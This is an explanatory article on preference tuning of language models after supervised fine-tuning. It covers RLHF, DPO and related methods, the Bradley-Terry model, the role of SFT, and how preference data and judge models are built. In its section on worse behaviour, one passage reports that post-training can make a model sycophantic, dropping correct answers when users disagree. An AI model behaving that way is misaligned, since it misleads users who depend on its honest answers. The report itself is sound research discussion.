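# Preference tuning of language models after supervised fine-tuning, and how it differs from RLHF

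## What preference tuning is and which methods belong to it

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference tuning then shifts the model towards answers that people prefer, or that another model prefers on their behalf. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common alternative that learns from the same comparisons between answers but has a simpler training procedure. There are also many related methods.

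Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a good example of what preference tuning can adjust. Someone is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One short, blunt answer tells them that they'll be fine and should rehearse, sleep and stop worrying. Another first acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and a proper rest. Neither answer contains a mistake, but they differ in tone, length and how quickly they reach the advice, and most people would prefer one to the other.

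Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches by imitation, so someone has to write the ideal answer, and two good writers would write different ones. Preference tuning uses choices between existing answers instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow* that raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the resulting change in what the model learns from: SFT takes a curated answer as its target, while preference optimization takes a ranking.

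The rejected answer also provides useful information. In an early experiment, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. The SFT model beat the human-written reference summaries 45% of the time. Training it further to imitate only the preferred summaries raised this to 52%. Training it on the same comparisons to make the preferred summary more likely and the rejected one less likely raised it to 83%. Some of that jump is suspect because the judge was itself a model trained on the same human comparisons. The average summary also grew from 24 words to 41, so a bias toward longer summaries may account for part of the gain.

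### Policies, pairs and drift

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiply those probabilities along an answer and the result is the probability of the whole answer. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning: a rule π that gives each possible answer y to a prompt x some probability π(y | x). Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum over tokens:

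log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1, and its log-probability is about −2.3. Each token adds zero or a negative number to the log-probability, so long answers tend to have lower totals than short ones, regardless of quality. This causes problems for some methods that compare these totals.

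A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In its basic form, it records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly. If two raters compare a warm and a blunt reply to a nervous speaker, one who slightly prefers the warm reply produces the same data point as one who finds the blunt reply insulting.

Training on such pairs could badly damage a model that was already good, so most methods keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and measure how far the policy drifts from it. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which is the log-probability the current policy gives an answer minus the log-probability the reference model gives it, averaged over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two models are identical. If there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50% while the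 tuned policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In RLHF and DPO, a coefficient called beta sets how heavily drift is penalized.

Drift in real training is far larger than in this toy case. Dong and colleagues cite the training behind Anthropic's Claude, where the average ratio between an answer's new and old probability exceeded e²⁵, or roughly 72 billion. The ratio compounds over tokens, so a 250-token answer reaches that ratio if each token becomes about 10% more probable.

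### From choices to scores

To learn from comparisons, a method needs some account of how choices relate to quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

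If two replies have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the warm reply scores one point above the blunt one, its chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. With a one-point gap, the model predicts that raters will prefer the blunt reply in 27 of 100 comparisons, so those choices aren't necessarily errors.

Only the gap matters. Add ten points to both replies and every prediction stays the same, so a score means nothing in isolation, and because raters only ever compare answers to the same prompt, nothing ties the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. (The derivation of DPO depends on this: an awkward term that varies only with the prompt cancels out of the difference.)

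The single score is also the most doubtful part of the model. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C 88% of the time, and no set of scores can produce a cycle in which C beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning theory, observes that people do produce such cycles when one quality decides one comparison and a different quality decides the next. Raters also disagree with each other. A 73% win rate could mean that every rater sometimes picks one response and sometimes the other, or that 73 raters in 100 always prefer the warmer response and the rest never do. The fitted gap between the scores is 1 in both cases, and the survey cites a result showing that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of raters behind them.

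Dong and colleagues trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. One gave each answer a Bradley-Terry score, and the other compared both answers side by side and picked the winner. On RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better answer, the scoring judge reached 99.4% on ordinary chat and the side-by-side judge 98.3%, so the Bradley-Terry approximation seems to lose little accuracy there. The results were also close on safety (87.8% and 89.7%), but on reasoning the side-by-side judge was well ahead, 94.7% to 86.4%. Cyclic preferences need not explain that gap, since seeing two solutions together may simply make it easier to find the step where one goes wrong.

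### Sorting the methods

Most preference tuning methods can be grouped by whether the developer trains a separate *reward model*, a model that gives an answer a single score, and by whether the policy generates new answers during training or learns from a fixed set.

| | Fixed set of answers | New answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate reward model** | SLiC-HF (sample-and-rank version) | RLHF; repeated rejection sampling; online DPO with reward-model labels |
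| **No separate reward model** | DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO; SLiC-HF (direct version) | Online DPO with a judge model's labels |

In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference model. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Among related methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) targets a fixed margin between the two answers, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, and simple preference optimization (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) use no reference model. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those the reward model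 scores highest. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs that the current policy has just written and that a reward model or a judge model (a language model used in place of a human rater) has just labelled.

The boundaries are not completely sharp. A single round of rejection sampling, with every answer drawn from the starting model, really belongs in the left-hand column. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) has two versions, which belong in different rows. The direct version trains on the existing human comparisons. In the sample-and-rank version, the SFT model generates new candidate answers once, and a model trained on the comparisons sorts them into winners and losers.

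Both questions matter in practice. Some writers call DPO and its relatives "reward-free", and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, uses the comparison to list the advantages of a separate reward model. Developers can reuse it to rerank or filter answers, and can audit it independently of the policy, but they have to train and run another large model. Fresh answers matter because a fixed set covers only what somebody collected beforehand, and a policy that drifts far enough will produce answers no rater ever compared. *AlphaDPO* (2024) presents online DPO as a way to get fresh answers without the policy gradients that RLHF needs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that repeated rounds of DPO consistently beat a single round, but that repeatedly generating and labelling answers is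 expensive.

The two columns are usually called *online* and *offline*. These terms are easy to confuse with *on-policy* and *off-policy*, which describe whether the model being trained wrote the answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two distinctions separate. Training on a fixed set of pairs that the SFT model wrote beforehand is offline, because no pairs are added during training. The answers are on-policy at the first step but become less so with each update. Pairs written by another company's model are off-policy from the start.

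### What people mean by RLHF

Writers disagree about whether "RLHF" includes methods such as DPO. Lambert treats RLHF as a subset of "preference fine-tuning", which also includes DPO and its relatives, but acknowledges that the term has colloquially come to cover several overlapping approaches. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, likewise use "preference tuning" for the whole family. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses RLHF narrowly, to mean training a reward model and optimizing against it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and treats DPO as the alternative. Dong and colleagues use the term more broadly, dividing "RLHF algorithms" into those that use reinforcement learning and those, including DPO, that don't.

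This causes confusion about particular models. Dong and colleagues name Zephyr, an open model from 2023, among the notable examples of RLHF, and a few pages later call it the milestone that popularized DPO. Lambert's author note also lists Zephyr and Tülu 2, both DPO models, among models "trained with RLHF". A reader who sees a claim that RLHF makes models more agreeable or more verbose has to check which method the developers used before concluding anything about reinforcement learning. The word "human" can also mislead, because the feedback often comes from a judge model. The narrow sense of RLHF seems better, if only because it lets the name distinguish between the methods.

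Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a similar name to RLHF, but it is separate from preference tuning because it doesn't use preferences. A program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or by running code against tests, and the result of the check is the reward. No program can check answers to the nervous speaker's question this way, so preference tuning is still needed for questions like it. The same reinforcement learning algorithm can optimize either a reward model's score or the result of a check, so the two kinds of training are distinguished by the source of the reward. One model can also get both. In 2024, Tülu 3's developers tuned it on roughly a million preference pairs and then ran RLVR on about 10,000 prompts, and the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models.

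### A short history

Learning from comparisons was applied to control problems before language models. Lambert takes a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the main starting point. In it, people compared short stretches of behaviour by agents playing Atari games, and a model trained on their choices supplied the reward. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied the idea to language models, with summarization as an early test case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) described InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers. The contractors preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI said it used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small changes in how it collected the data. Two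 alternatives to reinforcement learning appeared in May 2023, SLiC-HF in the middle of the month and DPO soon after. According to Lambert, no clearly influential model used DPO until Zephyr and Tülu 2 came out that autumn, because developers had been running it with too high a learning rate.

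## Starting from an instruction-tuned model

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not follow a question with an answer. Lambert's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A pretrained model might generate more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model outputs "Paris" and stops. Developers usually start preference tuning from an instruction-tuned model because comparing answers is of little use until the model reliably produces them.

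### What SFT teaches and what it leaves out

Developers put SFT examples into a *chat template*, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark who is speaking and where each turn ends. The model learns from these examples to write the assistant's turn and then produce the token that ends it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally counts only the answer's tokens. This loss is the answer's log-probability with the sign reversed, so the earlier three-token answer has a loss of about 2.3. If training raises the probability of its last token from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.6.

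In supervised fine-tuning, each token contributes its own term to the loss, regardless of how much it matters to the reader. In "do not take these two medicines together", the word "not" is one of seven words. A rater comparing that advice with a version without "not" would immediately see that the second version is dangerous, and the resulting label would apply to the whole answer.

SFT also has no way to mark an answer as bad. Raising the probability of the demonstration lowers the total probability of all other answers, but the loss doesn't distinguish a slightly clumsy answer from a harmful one. A preference pair identifies a specific answer as worse than another.

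*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates the difference between SFT and DPO with three possible answers: a preferred one, a rejected one and a third that nobody compared. The SFT loss reaches zero only if the preferred answer has a probability of 100%. The DPO loss also reaches zero if the three probabilities are 20%, 0% and 80%, because the preferred answer is then infinitely more probable than the rejected one. This is useful if the third answer is also good, but the DPO loss would be zero even if it were gibberish. Real training stops well short of this limit, but a preference pair still constrains only two answers, so the probabilities of all the others depend heavily on the model's earlier training.

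### Why SFT usually comes first

In RLHF and online DPO, the model being trained writes the answers that raters or judges compare. If both answers turn into invented conversations, choosing between them provides little information about tone or accuracy. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of post-training methods, calls SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or can't efficiently produce enough good samples.

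The SFT checkpoint (the saved model at the end of SFT) also commonly serves as the reference model. If the reference is a pretrained model that rarely writes in the assistant's format, the penalty for drifting from it discourages the policy from learning that format. With a reference that already uses the format, the policy can keep it without being penalized and drift only to give better answers. When other models wrote the preference pairs, developers can first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tests this approach on a vision-language model as a way to narrow the gap between the policy and its preference data.

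Preference tuning commonly follows supervised fine-tuning, but the DPO loss doesn't require that order. The loss uses a policy, a frozen reference model and a pair of answers, and a pretrained model can serve as both policy and reference. ORPO merges the two stages, and *Metis-SPECS* (2025) uses preference training as the first stage, before reinforcement learning.

### What happens when developers skip or vary SFT

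In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tested the usual order by training the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in four ways. For SFT, they used about 200,000 synthetic conversations filtered from UltraChat. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, rated by GPT-4. Each stage lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data. GPT-4 also judged the results, scoring answers out of 10 on MT-Bench and comparing answers with an older OpenAI model's on AlpacaEval.

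| Training | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Skipping SFT severely damaged the model's output, though some of the damage was to format. In one example from Tunstall and colleagues, the model without SFT correctly answered a riddle about overtaking the second runner in a race, in the same words as the model trained with both stages, but then kept printing empty role markers. Their conclusion that models can't learn from feedback at all without SFT therefore seems too strong.

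The evidence for adding DPO after SFT is also weaker than their phrase "a large increase in both benchmarks" suggests. MT-Bench rose by 0.36 points, but AlpacaEval rose by only 0.4 percentage points, with a reported uncertainty of more than a point on each figure. The comparison with further SFT is more convincing. Training the model to imitate the best answers in UltraFeedback made it worse on both tests, so DPO's benefit didn't come merely from seeing those answers.

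Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, varied the amount of SFT instead of only removing it. For each total number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, they used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none for SFT and the rest as preference pairs for DPO or KTO. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths.

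With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, shifting most of the budget to preference pairs worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share matched 20,000 with a 75% share. These comparisons assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Removing SFT still lowered performance, especially in maths. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before preference tuning improved results by 15–20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

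To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each model. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to work step by step. Running DPO directly on that model with 10,000 pairs produced some multi-step answers but didn't teach it the required format. Replacing 1,000 of the pairs with SFT examples largely solved the problem. Without SFT, lowering beta, which weakens the pull towards the reference model, also helped slightly. This is consistent with the reference model keeping answers short. Larger models eventually improved at summarization and instruction following without SFT, so the need for it depends on how much the desired answers differ from what the pretrained model already writes.

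The effect is strongest for models that call software tools, where a program has to read the output. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B without the initial SFT stage, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for both because the parser rejected every answer.

More SFT isn't always better, though. Tunstall and colleagues got their best model from one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and found that longer DPO runs made the model worse if SFT had lasted more than one epoch. By contrast, *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trained models to find security vulnerabilities in code, found that DPO and ORPO both worked better when they started from checkpoints with more SFT. DPO gained the most: it trailed ORPO after one epoch of SFT but overtook it after more. The results may differ because a general chat model needs only the format from SFT, while a model learning a specialized task also needs practice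 at the task. Neither experiment tests that explanation, so developers have to choose the amount of SFT by trying several checkpoints.

### Does this stage change only style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* in *LIMA*: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter Llama model with just 1,000 carefully selected examples and no preference tuning. Across 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The model also beat one trained on 52,000 examples.

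Human judges can reward a pleasant style, so the strongest version of the hypothesis needs a firmer measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply one. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program can also use a model's weights θ, the definition becomes:

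C(T at δ | θ) = min { length of P : P with access to θ scores at least δ on T }

Under this hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound.

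Some of these bounds are low. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The same methods brought a randomly initialized 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to only 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. A half-kilobyte program can't contain much mathematics, so nearly all the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights.

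Lambert rejects the word "superficial" in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that a few thousand examples can transform a model's scores on chat benchmarks, but says such gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. His main counterexample is reinforcement learning on maths problems, which can teach a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on a range of other reasoning tests. These longer answers contain work that the model needs to solve the problem, so they are more than a change of style.

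Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, add that performance on objective tests keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is compatible with their version of the hypothesis, because a higher score may require more information. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that a small set of examples is enough for any level of performance.

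The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lambert also thinks later training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, and in the same post he calls this view another name for the hypothesis. His best counterexample comes from RLVR, and he describes preference tuning itself as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) provides some direct evidence on preference tuning by comparing SFT and DPO checkpoints on formal reasoning problems that software can check. At 4 billion parameters, both checkpoints solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO checkpoint alone solved another 25, and the SFT checkpoint alone another 8. The pretrained model and SFT had therefore supplied nearly all the problem-solving ability. DPO mostly made the models more reliable. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct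 answers by 4.6 percentage points, a difference that a user who asks once would notice.

Tunstall and colleagues give an example of how style and correctness can be linked. In it, a startup spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. Their SFT model gave the total as $16,000. After DPO, the model wrote out the $4,000 for the second year and reached the correct total of $12,000. They chose the example because it was favourable, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

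Behaviour can also change for the worse. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) lists earlier findings that post-training affects the opinions a model expresses and its tendency to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). If a model starts dropping correct answers because users disagree, more than its tone has changed, even if it has learned no new facts.

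### Checking the checkpoint

Before preference tuning, a developer should sample answers from the SFT checkpoint using the chat template that later stages will use, because lower SFT loss doesn't guarantee better answers. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, didn't correlate with answer quality, so they chose their checkpoint by reading answers to 50 development prompts.

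To check format, a developer can follow Raghavendra and colleagues, who recorded by hand whether each answer was correct and, separately, whether it showed any steps and whether it followed the exact layout. If a program will read the output, the developer can also measure how often parsing fails. If it fails often, the developer needs more or better SFT examples, since preference pairs may not fix the problem.

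The developer should measure stopping separately from correctness, because a correct answer can still run on. This means counting how many answers end with the end-of-turn token and how many reach the length limit, and checking for stray role markers or invented user messages. In an exercise in Lambert's chapter, a small Olmo 2 model rambles and prints malformed markers at the start of SFT, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and stops.

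The last check is to sample several answers to each prompt and see whether they differ in substance. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two answers are sampled per prompt. If one answer has a 98% probability, about 39 prompts will yield two different answers. With a 60–40 split, about 480 will. Variety matters more when the policy generates its own training answers than when the pairs come from a fixed set.

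Too much SFT can remove this variety. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that over-trained checkpoints had over-confident token probabilities and gained less from later reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra epochs often kept improving the SFT score while reducing the potential for later gains. Both studied reinforcement learning rather than training on fixed preference pairs, so they don't establish a safe number of epochs for DPO. But they give developers good reason to keep several SFT checkpoints and try a short preference-tuning run from each, instead of just choosing the one with the highest SFT score.

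## Building the preference data

Once an SFT checkpoint produces varied, well-formed answers, the developer needs comparisons to train it on. Developers usually choose prompts, generate several answers to each, have a person or a model judge them, turn the judgements into pairs, filter the pairs and hold some back for testing. This work probably matters more than the choice of loss function. In his textbook chapter *Direct-Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert considers the algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

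### From prompts to preference pairs

The prompts should resemble what users will ask the finished model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes Dolci Think DPO, a preference dataset with 200,000 prompts. About a third come from collections of chat and instruction-following requests, 12% are about coding, 10% are about maths and 6% concern safety. To choose this mixture, the Olmo team first compared candidates using short answers, because long reasoning answers take a lot of compute to generate. It then generated reasoning answers for the three best mixtures and kept the one that worked best.

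The candidate answers can come from one model sampled several times or from several models. Suppose a judge scores four answers to the same prompt 5, 4, 4 and 2 out of 5. The developer can pair the 5 with the 2 for the clearest contrast, or use every combination except the tie, which gives five pairs. For the nervous speaker's question, a finished record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
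|---|---|
| Prompt | I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking. What should I do? |
| Chosen answer | That sounds stressful, but a little preparation will help. Run through the talk once tonight, decide which two points matter most, then get a proper night's sleep. |
| Rejected answer | You'll be fine. Rehearse, sleep and stop worrying. |
| Written by | Model A (chosen), model B (rejected) |
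| Judge's scores | 5 and 2 out of 5 |
| Split | Training |

DPO uses only the first three fields. The others are worth keeping so the developer can check whether one model wrote most of the chosen answers.

Filtering can treat the two sides of a pair differently. The Olmo team removed chosen answers that were on irrelevant topics or in which the model identified itself as another company's product. It did not filter the rejected answers this way, since their mistakes may provide a useful contrast. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) discarded any answer that hit the length limit. If one model hits the limit more often than the other, an unfinished last sentence can reveal which answer is the chosen one.

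The developer also has to keep test material out of the training set. The Olmo team removed a training example if it contained at least half of a benchmark question's eight-token sequences. Preference pairs need to be split into training and test sets by prompt. If one prompt produces five pairs and the developer splits them at random, the same answers will appear in both sets. Even with a clean split, accuracy on the held-out pairs measures only whether the model has learned the labels. If the judge always favours long answers, a model that does the same will score well.

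### People and models as judges

A choice between two answers combines many judgements. The slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things a single score reflects, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used.

Written instructions tell annotators which quality to prioritize when two conflict. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of four answers gives six pairs. They agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right choice and annotators made mistakes independently, this would mean each annotator was right about 84% of the time. But some of the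 disagreement is probably a matter of taste, which clearer instructions won't remove.

Manning's edition of Lambert's textbook lists the cost and complexity of collection as one of the two main challenges with preference data. Judge models are much cheaper than human annotators. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of using GPT-4o as the judge for Tülu 3 at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or roughly four cents per prompt. If people spent five minutes on each prompt and earned $20 an hour, the same job would take about 22,600 hours and cost around $450,000.

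*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard way of using a judge model and was the source of Zephyr's preference data. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues collected answers from four models in a larger pool. GPT-4 scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score. Developers turn these scores into pairs. Tülu 3's developers used an expanded version of the method, taking the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged across several benchmarks.

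Developers can also give the judge written principles. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads two answers and a principle, such as "prefer the less harmful answer," and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices replace human labels when the developer trains the reward model. This approach is more broadly called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), although the same labels also work for DPO. A developer can publish the principles, or change them and quickly relabel the data, but the judge may still apply good principles badly.

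Judge models often disagree with people. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 matches human annotators about 65% of the time. That isn't as bad as it looks, because InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, though the two figures come from different prompts. But a judge model's errors may do more damage, because a single model can repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset, while the mistakes of forty annotators with different tastes partly cancel out.

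Two well-known errors are that judges such as GPT-4 tend to prefer longer answers and answers that resemble their own. Lambert notes that chosen answers are therefore slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or another strong model with a similar style. Preference tuning can pass both tendencies on to the tuned model.

A simple first check for length bias is to count how often the chosen answer is longer. In a judged dataset made for a small OLMo 2 model, Curci and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a figure slightly above 50% doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Having people relabel a few hundred pairs would give stronger evidence, especially if they disagreed with the judge mostly when it picked the longer answer.

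### Using answers from the model being tuned

In late 2024, around the time of Tülu 3, the usual advice was to include some answers from the model being tuned. If the model would almost never write either answer in a pair, making one less probable may barely change the answers users see. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 and other datasets from that period showed the value of mixing the model's own answers into a larger pool.

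Tajwar and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had already given this advice a theoretical basis. They compared supervised learning, reinforcement learning and contrastive methods such as DPO on both toy problems and full-size language models. Sampling answers from the current model and pushing down the probability of bad answers both generally helped. Both make training *mode-seeking*, meaning it concentrates probability on a few good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the dataset. Suboptimal answers can therefore be useful, because if the model often writes a particular bad answer, training can make that answer less likely.

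### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2025. According to their *delta learning hypothesis*, the gap in quality between two answers can drive learning even if neither answer is good. Let μ(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x. The hypothesis concerns pairs where

μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected)

but the chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write. Imitating that answer shouldn't help. The hypothesis predicts that preference tuning on the pair can still improve the model, and can take it beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

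The simplest experiment by Geng and colleagues measures quality by the number of bold section headings, because headings are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer before further training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model began turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed it from 5.9. The model had learned the direction of the difference, not the number of headings in the chosen answer. The jump to 81.1 also shows how badly DPO can overshoot when the two answers differ in only one respect.

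They then tested general quality. In one experiment, they removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, and trained Llama models on the rest. In another, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The largest experiment started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and used the Tülu 3 prompts, but took all the answers from two small models. They always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen, so they didn't need a judge.

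| Starting model | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 63.9 |
| | SFT on the chosen answers from weaker models | 56.1 |
| | DPO on pairs from weaker models | 64.5 |
| | DPO, its own answers over Llama 3.2 3B's | 64.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | None | 57.2 |
| | DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| | DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| | DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
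| | DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The averages cover eight benchmarks for Llama and eleven for Tülu, so they can't be compared across the two starting models. The best pair of small models matched the original Tülu 3 data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. Labelling by model size also seems to work, since it agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave a similar average of 62.9.

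However, the best result doesn't clearly show learning from weak answers. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average score as the Tülu SFT model but scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, compared with Tülu's 31.2, so much of Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could come from ordinary learning from a stronger model. The pair of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B provides better evidence. The 1.5B model scores 66.2 on grade-school maths, well below Tülu's 76.0, yet DPO with its answers as the chosen ones raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

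To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each possible pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped only until they were about as good as those of Tülu, the model being tuned. But training on pairs from the 72B model and either the 32B or the 14B model made Tülu worse than it had been after SFT, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that training was lowering the probability of rejected answers that were much better than anything Tülu would normally write.

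They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Here each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions:

step ∝ θ_chosen − θ_rejected, with each direction scaled to length one

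If the chosen teacher's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct direction and the rejected teacher's has a cosine of 0.3, the difference between the two teachers' directions has a component of 0.3 towards the correct one. This is true even if the student is already better than both teachers. The teachers' errors also move the student in other directions, but in a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely line up with the student's own. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions.

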